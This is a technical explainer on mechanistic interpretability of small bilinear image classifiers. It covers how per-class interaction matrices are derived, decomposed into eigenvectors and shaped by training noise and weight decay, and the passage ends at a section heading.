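# Interpreting the weights of small bilinear image classifiers by matrix decomposition

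## What a bilinear image classifier computes

A bilinear image classifier is a small neural network that scores each possible label of an image by a weighted sum of products of pixel pairs. Most neural networks apply a fixed nonlinear function to their intermediate values, which makes it hard to tell from the trained weights alone what the network will respond to. A bilinear classifier has no such function. Its score for each class is a quadratic formula in the pixels, which can be calculated exactly from the weights and written as one symmetric matrix per class. Researchers can then decompose each matrix into directions that have one value per pixel and view them as images.

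Interest in these models comes from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to break trained networks into parts people can understand. Most current work starts from activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs on a dataset. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) object in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-based Mechanistic Interpretability* that such methods show which features are present but not how the network forms them, and that the results may not carry over to inputs unlike the dataset. (An MLP, or multi-layer perceptron, is the most basic kind of neural network.) A formula derived directly from the weights holds for every input, but only some kinds of network allow one.

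### From one template to pairs of pixels

The simplest image classifier is linear. For a 28-by-28 greyscale image of a handwritten digit, the input is a list x of 784 pixel brightness values. The classifier stores 784 weights for each digit and computes the digit's raw score, or logit, as the inner product of x and those weights. That is, it multiplies each pixel's brightness by its weight and sums the results, usually with an added constant. It picks the digit with the highest logit, and softmax converts the ten logits into probabilities. A digit's weights can be arranged as a 28-by-28 image, called a template, with high values where ink counts for the digit and low values where ink counts against it. The templates are more or less a full interpretation of the classifier, because a pixel of a given brightness adds the same amount to a logit regardless of the other pixels.

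Whether that is good enough depends on the images. MNIST, the standard test set, has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in this format. *Fashion-MNIST* (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017) kept the format but replaced the digits with 70,000 product photographs of clothing, shoes and bags in ten categories. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Netzer, Wang and colleagues) introduced SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which has more than 600,000 digits cropped from street-level photographs to 32×32 pixels, with the blur, shadows and varied lettering of real house numbers.

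Xiao and colleagues found that logistic regression, a linear classifier, gets about 91% of MNIST test images right and about 84% of Fashion-MNIST. On SVHN, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports only 23% for a linear model, where guessing would give about 10%. This is probably partly because some house numbers are light on dark and others dark on light, so a template that matches the first kind gives the second kind a low score. The same paper reports 83.8% for a single bilinear layer and 85.7% for a single conventional layer. Products of pixels therefore provide nearly all the improvement that the usual nonlinearity provides on this task, falling about two percentage points short.

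### The bilinear layer

A bilinear layer multiplies two linear maps of the same input, element by element. With a final linear map to the classes, the whole classifier is

logits = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx)).

W and V are matrices of learned weights with the same shape, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and P combines the resulting products into ten logits. Each row w of W and the matching row v of V make up one hidden unit. The unit compares the image x with these two templates and multiplies the results to get (w·x)(v·x). Each factor is linear in x, but the product is not, since doubling the brightness of the image quadruples it.

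The image models of Pearce and colleagues also have a linear embedding, which maps the pixels to an internal space of a few hundred dimensions, and a linear unembedding, which maps the result to the class logits. The formula keeps the same form because two linear maps in a row are equivalent to one, so the embedding merges into W and V and the unembedding into P. From here on, W, V and P are the merged matrices and x is the image itself.

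The bilinear layer comes from language modelling. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated linear units, layers that multiply two linear maps of the input after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. The bilinear layer is the variant without the nonlinear function. Shazeer traced the idea to Dauphin and colleagues (2016), who had credited Mnih and Hinton (2007). At equal parameter counts, a language model with bilinear layers reached a held-out log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.648, compared with 1.677 for the conventional ReLU and 1.636 for SwiGLU, a gated variant that many later language models adopted. Shazeer did not explain the gains.

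*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) showed that a three-way array of numbers describes a bilinear layer completely, and proposed interpreting the layer by applying matrix and tensor decompositions to that array. It contained no experiments. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) reported the first ones in *Weight-based Decomposition*, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST classifiers and small language models. With Oramas and Sharkey, they then wrote the longer 2024 paper, which ICLR, a machine-learning conference, published in 2025. Related work is still scarce. In *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026) found only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this kind of multiplicative structure in language models.

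### Why a ReLU layer has no such formula

ReLU, the most common nonlinearity, replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For a given image, some hidden units are positive and the rest are zero. The layer is linear and easy to read across all images that share the same pattern of positive and zero units. *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes this geometrically, with the ReLUs dividing the input space into flat-sided cells that each have their own linear map (plus a constant, if there are biases).

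If a layer has 300 ReLU units and no row of its weight matrix is a linear combination of the others, every on-off pattern of the units occurs for some input. That gives 2³⁰⁰ cells, or about 10⁹⁰, each with its own linear map. These are too many for anyone to read, and finding which map applies to an image requires running the layer on that image first.

Sharkey makes the same point algebraically, writing both kinds of layer as a linear map of the input multiplied by a "modifier" m(x). For a ReLU layer, the modifier is a list of zeros and ones. The only general way to find it is to compute the layer's output and check which units are nonzero, which is circular if the aim is to explain that output. For a bilinear layer, the modifier is Wx, another linear map of the input.

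A bilinear layer can be written as a single expression, valid for all images, in which each pair of pixels has one fixed coefficient. A ReLU layer has no such expression, although its weights also determine it completely. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) also argues for polynomials in general because a polynomial applied to a polynomial is again a polynomial, so stacked layers still have a single expression, although its degree is higher.

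### One matrix per class

Start with one hidden unit. Multiplying out its two inner products gives

(w·x)(v·x) = Σᵢⱼ wᵢvⱼxᵢxⱼ = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x.

The matrix wvᵀ, which Pearce and colleagues call the unit's interaction matrix, has one row and one column for every pixel. Its entry in row i and column j is wᵢvⱼ, the coefficient of the product of pixels i and j. For a 28×28 image, the matrix has 784 × 784 = 614,656 entries, all computed from the 1,568 numbers in w and v.

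The table contains something redundant. The entry at (i, j) and the entry at (j, i) multiply the same product, xᵢxⱼ, so only their sum affects the output. Entries of 5 and 1 do the same job as 3 and 3. It is convenient to settle on the even split, and the general argument for doing so takes two lines. Any square matrix M is the sum of a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part A = ½(M − Mᵀ), which changes sign when its rows and columns trade places. The number xᵀAx equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, and since Aᵀ = −A it also equals −xᵀAx. Only zero equals its own negative. The antisymmetric part therefore contributes nothing on any image, and the unit's matrix becomes

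½(wvᵀ + vwᵀ).

The interaction matrix wvᵀ is usually not symmetric, but it can be replaced with a symmetric matrix that computes the same thing, because its antisymmetric part contributes nothing to the output. Dooms and colleagues make this replacement after training, with no loss. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (2025) is not quite right in saying that the vanishing of the antisymmetric part implies that the interaction matrix is symmetric.

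One benefit of the replacement is that the classifier's function determines every entry of the symmetric matrix. For an image with only pixel i lit, at brightness 1, the quadratic form outputs the diagonal entry at i. With only pixels i and j lit, both at brightness 1, it outputs the sum of their diagonal entries plus twice the entry at (i, j). W and V, however, are not unique. Doubling w and halving v, or swapping them, changes the weights but not the function, so the scale of w in a picture, and even its place in W rather than V, may be an accident of training.

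Going from one unit to a whole class only takes a sum. For a chosen class, P holds one weight pₖ for each hidden unit k, and

Q = Σₖ pₖ · ½(wₖvₖᵀ + vₖwₖᵀ), with logit = xᵀQx.

This Q is the interaction matrix of the class. Stacking the matrices for all ten classes gives the bilinear tensor, a 10 × 784 × 784 array with about 6.1 million entries. A classifier with 300 hidden units has fewer than half a million weights in its merged W, V and P. The tensor's entries are heavily constrained because the same 300 pairs of templates generate all ten matrices.

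Any weighting of the outputs also has an interaction matrix, which is the weighted sum of the class matrices. The weighting is called an output direction. For example, subtracting the matrix for 9 from the matrix for 4 gives a matrix whose quadratic form is positive when the classifier scores 4 higher than 9 and negative when it scores 9 higher.

### Eigenvectors

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues point out in *Weight-based interpretability*, a plain-language account of the work, that the matrix Q is hard to visualise for anything beyond a toy problem. Images are an especially bad case because a table of pixel pairs has no spatial layout. Eigendecomposition gets around this by replacing the table with a list of directions that can each be displayed as an image.

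An eigenvector of Q is a direction that Q only stretches: Qv = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. Most matrices turn most directions, and some matrices have no real eigenvectors at all. Symmetric matrices behave much better. The spectral theorem guarantees that a symmetric matrix with d rows has d eigenvectors of length one, all at right angles to each other, with real eigenvalues. It follows that

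Q = λ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + λ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + …, and so xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁·x)² + λ₂(v₂·x)² + …

(The literature uses the letter v both for the rows of V and for eigenvectors. With a number attached, as here, it means an eigenvector.)

The second line shows why the decomposition is useful. The logit was a sum over hundreds of thousands of products of pixels, but in terms of eigenvectors it has no cross terms. Each eigenvector contributes its squared dot product with the image, multiplied by its eigenvalue λ, and the logit is the sum of these contributions. A square is never negative, so an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue can only raise the logit and one with a negative eigenvalue can only lower it. The absolute value of λ ranks the eigenvectors, and the full list of eigenvalues is the spectrum of Q.

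An eigenvector looks like a linear classifier's template when printed, but its term in the output depends on the square of its overlap with the input image. Replacing v with −v therefore changes nothing, and the overall sign of the picture is arbitrary. An image that overlaps only the positive regions of the picture gets a large term, and so does one that overlaps only the negative regions. An image that covers both gets a small term because the two parts cancel before the squaring. Pearce and colleagues compare this to an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds.

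Those researchers compute the eigenvectors in the model's internal space, after the embedding, and then map each one back to pixels through the embedding weights to draw it. The sum of squares is still exact, but the pictures may not be at right angles to each other or equal in length, and the eigenvalues differ from those of the merged 784 × 784 matrix.

### A two-pixel example

The smallest interesting case has an image of two pixels and a logit equal to their product, x₁x₂. One hidden unit with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1) computes it. The symmetric matrix is

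Q = [[0, ½], [½, 0]].

Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue +½, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −½. Written out, the decomposition is

x₁x₂ = ½ · (x₁ + x₂)²/2 − ½ · (x₁ − x₂)²/2.

Some values, including a negative one for images from which someone has subtracted the average brightness:

| Pixels (x₁, x₂) | Term from (1, 1)/√2 | Term from (1, −1)/√2 | Sum | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
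| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, one pixel is lit and the logit is zero because the two eigenvectors make equal and opposite contributions. Someone who looked only at the positive eigenvector would conclude that a single lit pixel counts as evidence for the class, at a quarter of the strength of both pixels together. The negative eigenvector cancels that evidence, so the logit is positive only when both pixels are lit.

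The same arrangement also appears in trained networks. In a small bilinear language model, Pearce and colleagues found an output that became active when a negation such as "not" was combined with a word of negative sentiment such as "bad". The output's matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. The negation or the negative word alone activated both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancelled.

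For a general hidden unit with rows w and v, the symmetric matrix has at most two eigenvalues that are not zero:

½(w·v + |w||v|) and ½(w·v − |w||v|),

where |w| is the length of w. The derivation uses the schoolbook identity ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)². Rescale w and v to length one, apply the identity to their inner products with x, and multiply the result by |w||v|. The unit's output is now a difference of two squares, one along the sum of the rescaled rows and one along their difference. Sum and difference are at right angles because the rescaled rows have equal length, so these are the eigenvectors, and dividing out their own lengths leaves the two eigenvalues above.

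The magnitude of an inner product never exceeds the product of the lengths, so the first eigenvalue is never negative and the second is never positive. Their relative sizes depend on the angle between the two templates. The templates w = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) are nearly parallel. Their inner product is 24 and the product of their lengths is 25, so the eigenvalues are 24.5 and −0.5, and the unit is close to a single positive square. Perpendicular templates, as in the two-pixel example, give equal and opposite eigenvalues. Unless its templates are exactly parallel, a unit cannot add a positive square to a logit without also adding a negative one. Some of the negative directions in a class matrix may therefore be by-products of this construction that other units did not cancel, and they need not correspond to any evidence against the class that the classifier learned from the training data.

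### What singular values leave out

Singular value decomposition (SVD) is related to eigendecomposition but works on any matrix, square or not. It expresses the matrix as a sum of terms σabᵀ, where the singular values σ are never negative. The vectors a have length one and are at right angles to each other, and so are the vectors b.

The two methods nearly agree on a symmetric matrix. The singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues, σ = |λ|, because a term such as −½vvᵀ is rewritten as ½(−v)vᵀ, with the minus sign moved into one of the vectors. In a class matrix, that sign distinguishes evidence for the class from evidence against it. A ranked list of singular values mixes the two, and telling them apart requires checking whether a and b point in the same direction or opposite directions in each term.

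SVD has a worse problem with the two-pixel matrix. The eigenvalues, +½ and −½, are different, so the eigenvectors are fixed up to sign. But the singular values are both ½, so the singular vectors are not unique. One valid SVD pairs a = (1, 0) with b = (0, 1) and then the reverse, which gives the two raw pixels instead of their sum and difference. Exact ties are rare in trained weights, but a positive and a negative eigenvalue could plausibly be close in magnitude, and then a small change in the weights can mix their directions in the SVD. Eigendecomposition is therefore safer for the matrix of a single class. SVD is more useful for the whole tensor, which becomes a rectangular matrix when its two pixel axes are flattened into one.

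### Brightness and sign

A bilinear classifier without biases (learned constants added to Wx and Vx) has two exact symmetries. Replacing the image x with −x flips the sign of both factors in every hidden unit, so the logits don't change. Multiplying x by c multiplies every logit by c². In a linear classifier without biases, replacing x with −x reverses the ranking of the classes, and multiplying x by c multiplies the logits by c.

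Despite the first symmetry, an image x and its photographic negative generally get different logits, because the negative is 1 − x, not −x, when pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The negative is −x only if zero represents mid-grey, as it does after subtracting ½ from every pixel.

The second symmetry does not change the winning class, but it does change the probabilities. If two classes have logits 4 and 2 and the rest are far behind, softmax gives the leader about 88%. Halving the brightness reduces those logits to 1 and ½, and the leader's share between the two classes drops to about 62%. An entirely black image has ten logits of zero, so every digit gets 10% whatever the weights are. Biases remove both symmetries by adding linear and constant terms to the formula, but Pearce and colleagues left them out of most of their models because accuracy did not suffer. This makes sense on MNIST,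 where most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. For a pixel that is exactly 0 or 1, x² equals x, so the diagonal of Q can largely replace a linear template.

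## Training a classifier whose weights can be read

Every bilinear classifier has exact interaction matrices, but their eigenvectors do not always show recognizable patterns. Two models can classify handwritten digits almost equally well even though the eigenvectors of one resemble pen strokes and those of the other resemble static with a few bright dots near the border. Most of the difference comes from whether the training images contained random noise.

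### The recipe

The MNIST model in the ICLR paper by Pearce and colleagues has a linear embedding from 784 pixels to 512 dimensions, one bilinear layer with 512 hidden units, and a linear unembedding to ten logits. The optimiser is AdamW, a form of gradient descent that also shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. This shrinkage is called weight decay, and its setting is 1.0. The learning rate starts at 0.001 and falls along a cosine curve. Each step uses a batch of 2,048 images, and training lasts 20 to 100 epochs (passes through the training set). The training code adds Gaussian noise of "norm 0.5" to each image.

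A noise norm of 0.5 is best read as a standard deviation of about 0.5 on every pixel. "Norm" usually means the length of a whole vector, but it almost certainly doesn't here. Pearce and colleagues put the norm of an average digit at about 0.3, which matches the root-mean-square brightness per pixel of an MNIST image when brightness runs from 0 to 1. The length of such an image is about 9. They also describe a digit with noise of norm 1 as heavily distorted but discernible, whereas noise with a total length of 1 would change each pixel by only about 0.04, too little to notice.

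The earlier workshop paper by Pearce and colleagues used a narrower network, with 300 dimensions and 300 hidden units, and a learning rate that decayed exponentially. It also added "latent noise" to the pixels and to the inputs of the bilinear layer and the unembedding. The noise parameter of 0.33 is relative to the spread of the values at each of these places, so on MNIST pixels the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.1, a fifth of the level in the later paper.

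Others have used different amounts of noise and weight decay. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* follows the ICLR procedure on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but with more noise and far less weight decay. For SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, Dooms and colleagues kept the strong weight decay and reduced the noise. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) list no noise for their SVHN models, but they compared whole models numerically, so they needed clean pictures less. All five recipes use AdamW with a learning rate of 0.001.

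| Recipe | Images | Noise | Weight decay | Batch size | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearce and colleagues, ICLR | MNIST | 0.5, input only | 1.0 | 2,048 | 20–100 |
| Pearce and colleagues, workshop | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 0.33 (relative), every layer | 0.5 for MNIST, 1.0 for Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 20–100 |
| *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra* | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 1.0, input only | 0.1 | 2,048 | 20 |
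| Dooms and colleagues | SVHN | 0.3, input only | 1.0 | 2,048 | 20 |
| Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues | SVHN | none listed | 0.5 | 248 | 20 per stage |

According to the ICLR paper, none of these settings except the input noise affects the results much, because the model is so small.

### Pixels that are almost always black

MNIST digits are centered in the frame, so the pixels near the border are black in nearly every image. A weight on a black pixel multiplies zero and has no effect on the output. The training images therefore hardly constrain the weights on border pixels.

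If a pixel is black in every training image, its embedding weights receive no gradient and keep their random starting values, apart from weight decay. If it is bright in a few unusual images, training can use it to memorise their labels. For example, a large weight there may correct the score of one 7 that touches the edge without changing the scores of the thousands of images where the pixel is black. AdamW probably makes this worse, because it divides each weight's steps by the recent size of its gradients, so even rare gradients can produce large steps.

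Pearce and colleagues found that, without regularisation, the eigenvectors were grainy pictures with large values around the periphery, which they attributed to overfitting on outlier images. The ICLR paper describes the same concentration on a few outlying pixels and suggests using it to detect overfitting without running the model on any data.

Weight decay alone removes such values slowly. Each step multiplies a weight by one minus the product of the learning rate and the decay setting. The ICLR recipe takes about 30 steps per epoch at an average learning rate of 0.0005, so 20 epochs shrink a weight that receives no gradient by only about a quarter. Adding noise to the images is more direct, because then no pixel is black in every image.

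### What noise does to a logit

The effect of noise on a bilinear classifier has an exact formula. Suppose the training code replaces an image x with x + ε, where the entries of ε are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and variance σ². Let aᵢ = vᵢ·x be the image's overlap with eigenvector i, and ηᵢ = vᵢ·ε the noise's overlap. The eigenvectors have length one and are at right angles, so the ηᵢ are also independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². The contribution of eigenvector i becomes

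λᵢ(aᵢ + ηᵢ)² = λᵢaᵢ² + 2λᵢaᵢηᵢ + λᵢηᵢ².

The first term is the contribution on the clean image. The second averages to zero and has variance 4σ²λᵢ²aᵢ². The third averages to σ²λᵢ and has variance 2σ⁴λᵢ², because the square of a Gaussian number with variance σ² has variance 2σ⁴. These two terms are uncorrelated, since ηᵢ³ averages to zero, so their variances add. Summing over the eigenvectors gives

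mean of the logit = xᵀQx + σ² tr Q,

variance of the logit = 4σ² xᵀQ²x + 2σ⁴ tr(Q²).

Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute such averages for polynomial networks of any degree using Isserlis' theorem, which turns the average of a product of Gaussian numbers into a sum over the ways of pairing them.

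The logit x₁x₂ on a two-pixel image, with the image (1, 1) and σ = 0.5, is an easy check. The matrix Q has ½ in both off-diagonal positions and zeros on the diagonal, so its trace is zero and the mean logit stays at 1. Both xᵀQ²x and tr(Q²) equal ½, so the variance is 0.5 + 0.0625 = 0.5625 and the standard deviation is 0.75. Multiplying out (1 + ε₁)(1 + ε₂) directly gives the same variance.

The first part of the variance, 4σ² xᵀQ²x, depends on the image. It equals σ² times the squared length of the logit's gradient, so it is large when small changes to the image would change the logit a lot. The second part, 2σ⁴ tr(Q²), is the same for every image. Because Q is symmetric, tr(Q²) is the sum of the squares of all 614,656 entries, including those for pairs of pixels that are black in every training image. Even small entries can therefore add up to a large variance. If every entry were 0.004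 in size, this term alone would give the logit a standard deviation of about 1.1 under noise with σ = 0.5.

Random variation in the logits raises the training loss. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives the correct label. It is a convex function of the logits, which means that the average loss over noisy logits is at least the loss at their average. For small noise, the variance adds roughly

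½ Σ pₐp_b · Var(logit a − logit b),

where the sum runs over pairs of classes and pₐ and p_b are their probabilities. Variation common to all ten logits cancels in the differences. The noise therefore penalises large entries in the differences between class matrices, and a large weight survives only if it helps classify the digits by more than it costs. Weights on border pixels rarely do.

The mean shift σ² tr Q is the same for every image, so during training it acts like a constant added to each class score, even in a model without biases. If two classes have traces that differ by 2, for example, noise with σ = 0.5 changes the gap between their logits by 0.5 on average. The shift disappears on clean test images.

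### Other kinds of noise and augmentation

In the ICLR paper, test accuracy was 97.6% without noise, 98.1% with moderate noise and 97.2% with noise of norm 1. The top eigenvectors looked more like digits as the noise increased, so the most readable model was slightly less accurate than the most accurate one. The workshop paper reports a similar gain from latent noise, from 98.05% to 98.34%. An accuracy near 98% on 10,000 test images has a standard error of about 0.14 percentage points, so both gains are probably real, but a difference of 0.1 points could easily be chance.

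Dense Gaussian noise worked better than the alternatives Pearce and colleagues tried. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, gave lower accuracy and less readable eigenvectors. Perlin noise, which consists of smooth random patches, performed worst, and the model still overfit. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, made no visible difference even at rates above 0.5.

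They also tried shifting, rotating and blurring the training images. The accuracies below are for models trained without the augmentation and models trained with the strongest version of it.

| Augmentation | Effect on eigenvectors | Accuracy without noise | Accuracy with noise of norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 7 pixels | Smoother; one pattern appears in several positions | 97.6% → 96.8% | 98.1% → 96.7% |
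| Rotation, up to 40 degrees | Broader strokes | 97.6% → 97.5% | 98.1% → 97.4% |
| Blur, up to 1 sigma | Slightly smoother | 97.6% → 97.0% | 98.1% → 97.8% |

Mild translation or rotation did no harm, and each reached 98.2% when combined with noise. But translation, rotation and blur are not substitutes for noise. Without it, the edge artefacts remained and only became smoother. This makes sense, because a slightly shifted or blurred digit still leaves most of the border black. Translation also makes a model take longer to read, because an eigenvector has its pattern at a fixed position, so recognising the same stroke in several places takes several eigenvectors.

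### Counting the directions that matter

Trained eigenvalues are almost never exactly zero, so counting the nonzero ones doesn't show how many eigenvectors matter. Pearce and colleagues use (L₁/L₂)², which is the squared sum of the absolute values divided by the sum of the squares. For a list with k equal nonzero entries and zeros elsewhere, this is k²/k = k, the number of nonzero entries. When the nonzero entries differ in size, smaller ones count for less, so (3, 1, 0, 0) scores 16/10 = 1.6 rather than 2.

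The measure gives an effective rank when applied to the eigenvalues of a class matrix, and an effective number of pixels when applied to an eigenvector's pixel values. The colour scales run from 0 to 180 for the eigenvalues and from 280 to 400 pixels, out of 784, for the top five eigenvectors. An image of Gaussian noise would score about 500, so even the sparsest of these eigenvectors covers far more than a few pixels.

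A long tail of weak eigenvalues can inflate the effective rank. Ten eigenvalues of 1 and five hundred of 0.05 give a value of about 109, although only ten stand out in the spectrum. A matrix can therefore have a high effective rank even when a few eigenvectors contribute most of its output.

### Disagreements about noise and weight decay

In Appendix E of the ICLR paper, input noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, and weight decay reduces it. The main text cites this appendix but states that more input noise produces a lower-rank spectrum, which contradicts it. The appendix is more credible because it contains the measurement.

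The noise formula also supports the appendix. For a fixed total, the sum of squared eigenvalues is smallest when the total is spread over many eigenvectors. For example, the squared sum is 1 for one eigenvalue of 1 but ¼ for four eigenvalues of ¼. Weight decay has the opposite effect because it shrinks the factors p, w and v of each hidden unit instead of their product. If w and v are parallel, the squared weights of a unit that contributes an eigenvalue λ must total at least 3λ^(2/3). The minimum is 3 for one eigenvalue of 1 and about 4.8 for four eigenvalues of ¼, so concentrating the strength in one direction requires a smaller total of squared weights. AdamW's weight decay is not exactly a penalty on squared weights, but its effect should be similar.

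The two papers also differ on noise between layers. In the workshop paper, Pearce and colleagues argued that this noise should improve the "handoff" between layers, since features would have to be strong enough to stand out from random activations. In the ICLR paper, they report that noise on the activations had no measurable effect, perhaps because the models were shallow. Latent noise also includes noise on the pixels, so the pixel noise alone may account for the earlier gain.

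The workshop paper reports that a weight decay of 0.5 made the pictures less grainy and lowered accuracy. With latent noise as well, accuracy was the same as with no regularisation. The ICLR paper reports that weight decay had little effect on the eigenvectors but a strong effect on the eigenvalues, shrinking the long tail of unimportant ones towards zero. Batch size may explain part of the difference between the papers' results. The workshop models used batches of 100, which give 600 steps per epoch instead of the ICLR models' 30, and each step shrinks the weights. Even at half the decay setting, the workshop models could undergo up to about ten times as much shrinking per epoch, depending on how fast their learning rate fell. The same weight decay value therefore has a different effect in each recipe.

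### Biases

The analysis can also include biases. With biases b₁ and b₂, the hidden layer computes (Wx + b₁) ⊙ (Vx + b₂). Append a constant 1 to the image to get x′ = (x, 1), and append the biases to the weight matrices as an extra column, so that W′ = [W; b₁] and V′ = [V; b₂]. The layer is then (W′x′) ⊙ (V′x′), which has no biases. (The ICLR paper prints b₂ in both matrices, evidently a typing error.)

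The interaction matrix of a class grows from 784 to 785 rows and columns:

Q′ = [[Q, q], [qᵀ, q₀]], so that logit = xᵀQx + 2q·x + q₀.

Q is the same matrix as before. If bₖ and cₖ are the two biases of hidden unit k, then q = ½ Σₖ pₖ(cₖwₖ + bₖvₖ) and q₀ = Σₖ pₖbₖcₖ. Pearce and colleagues call the logit's three terms the interaction, linear and constant terms. The linear term is an ordinary template and can be viewed as a separate image. Input noise penalises the linear term along with Q, because the first part of the variance becomes 4σ²|Qx + q|², but does not penalise the constant term.

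An eigenvector of Q′ has one extra entry v₀ and contributes λ(v·x + v₀)² to the logit, so its picture makes sense only together with v₀. The eigenvectors also depend on the choice of 1 as the constant. Appending 10 and dividing the biases by 10 would give the same classifier but different eigenvectors. This matters because the extra dimension can be prominent. *Bilinear*, the documentation for the published code, puts it first and explains that it is often the most important. Looking at the three terms separately avoids the problem.

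Biases matter when a task needs a threshold or a single-pixel effect that quadratic terms cannot imitate. For example, a classifier may have to decide whether an image closely matches a target or its negative. Pearce and colleagues found that without biases, training on this task settles on "quadratic invariances", quadratic quantities that happen to stay nearly constant across the training images and so can replace a threshold. They add that training often uses these quantities even when biases are available. The replacement fails on images where the quantity changes.

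Without biases, three stacked bilinear layers can produce only products of exactly eight pixel values, counting repeats. Dooms and colleagues therefore gave every hidden layer a constant input, which also allows products of fewer values. It is less clear that a single layer needs biases, even on SVHN. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues reached 83–85% validation accuracy on that dataset without biases, about the same as Dooms and colleagues' single layer with biases, although the two groups used different amounts of data.

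### Reading a model that nobody would have trained

Training with noise and weight decay changes the weights, so an exact explanation of the regularised model does not explain a classifier that was already trained without them.

The objection is fairly weak for MNIST, because moderate noise raises accuracy and someone tuning the model for accuracy alone would probably add some anyway. Overfitting also makes ordinary networks harder to read. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) tracks the best quadratic approximation of a ReLU network through an unusually long training run on MNIST. For one randomly chosen class, the pictures were easiest to interpret between about 4,000 and 16,000 steps, after which the network began to overfit. This was judged by eye for a single class, but it suggests that readable weights come partly from good training in general.

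The objection is stronger for clothing images. *Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra* compares two-layer networks trained with noise of standard deviation 1.0. On MNIST, the bilinear network reached 97.8%, equal to SwiGLU and within 0.1 points of gated ReLU and GELU layers (GELU is a smooth relative of ReLU). On Fashion-MNIST, it reached 84.6%, compared with 84.2% for ReLU and 86.8% for GELU. That is barely better than logistic regression trained without noise, so the training recipe is probably destroying detail that the classifier needs.

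The unregularised model also has exact eigenvectors. Their bright border pixels accurately show that the classifier gives weight to the border, which someone checking it for faults would want to see. Pearce and colleagues suggest that many sets of weights perform equally well and that regularisation helps select a more interpretable one. But two classifiers that are equally accurate on test digits can still disagree on any image with bright border pixels, so a practitioner who must explain an existing bilinear model has to decompose that model's own weights, even if the resulting pictures are untidy.

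## Finding what drives one class: eigenvectors of its interaction matrix

Decomposing a trained bilinear classifier takes its weights and a few lines of code, but no images. For each class, the decomposition produces a list of pictures, each with a signed number that gives its strength. Interpreting the pictures correctly is harder than computing them.

### The procedure

The steps below follow the ICLR paper by Pearce and colleagues, with its 512-dimensional MNIST model as the example. They use the unmerged weights. The embedding E maps the 784 pixels of an image x to an internal vector Ex with 512 entries. W and V act on that vector, and P maps the hidden units to the ten logits.

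1. Choose an output direction u, which is a list of ten weights, one per class. For the digit 5, put a 1 in the position for 5 and zeros elsewhere. To study what separates 4 from 9, put 1 in the position for 4 and −1 in the position for 9.
2. Multiply u by P to get a weight pₖ for each hidden unit k, and add up the units' matrices with these weights: M = Σₖ pₖwₖvₖᵀ.
3. Symmetrise the sum: Q = ½(M + Mᵀ).
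4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of Q.
5. Sort them by eigenvalue, so that the most positive are at one end and the most negative at the other.
6. Map each eigenvector v to pixels by computing Eᵀv. This is the right picture to draw because v·(Ex) = (Eᵀv)·x, so the classifier in effect compares the image with Eᵀv.
7. Plot each picture with positive values in blue, negative values in red and zero in white.

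In Python-like pseudocode:

```
u = zeros(10); u[5] = 1          # the digit 5
p = u @ P                        # one weight per hidden unit
M = W.T @ (p[:, None] * V)       # sum of p_k w_k v_k^T
Q = (M + M.T) / 2
lam, vecs = eigh(Q)              # ascending eigenvalues, eigenvectors in columns
pictures = (vecs.T @ E).reshape(512, 28, 28)
show(pictures[-4:], lam[-4:])    # strongest positive directions
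show(pictures[:4], lam[:4])      # strongest negative directions
```

For any image, the sum of λ(v·Ex)² over all 512 eigenvectors should equal the model's logit up to rounding, so comparing the two is a good test of the code.

The symmetrising step is easy to forget, and omitting it raises no error. In both NumPy and PyTorch, `eigh` assumes that its input is symmetric and by default reads only the lower triangle. Given an asymmetric M, it returns the eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix that has the same lower triangle as M.

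A laptop can form and decompose M for all ten digits in at most a few seconds. Forming M takes 512³, or about 134 million, multiplications, and the eigendecomposition takes a modest multiple of that. Merging the embedding into W and V first would give a 784 × 784 matrix and take roughly 3.6 times as long. At least 272 of that matrix's 784 eigenvalues would be zero, because the embedding reduces each image to 512 dimensions.

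For much wider models, SciPy's `eigsh` routine can compute just the strongest eigenvectors without storing Q. It needs only a function that takes a vector z and returns Qz = ½[Wᵀ(p ⊙ Vz) + Vᵀ(p ⊙ Wz)]. *Recipe* describes the same technique for Hessians, the far larger matrices of second derivatives of a network's training loss.

### One class or a difference of classes

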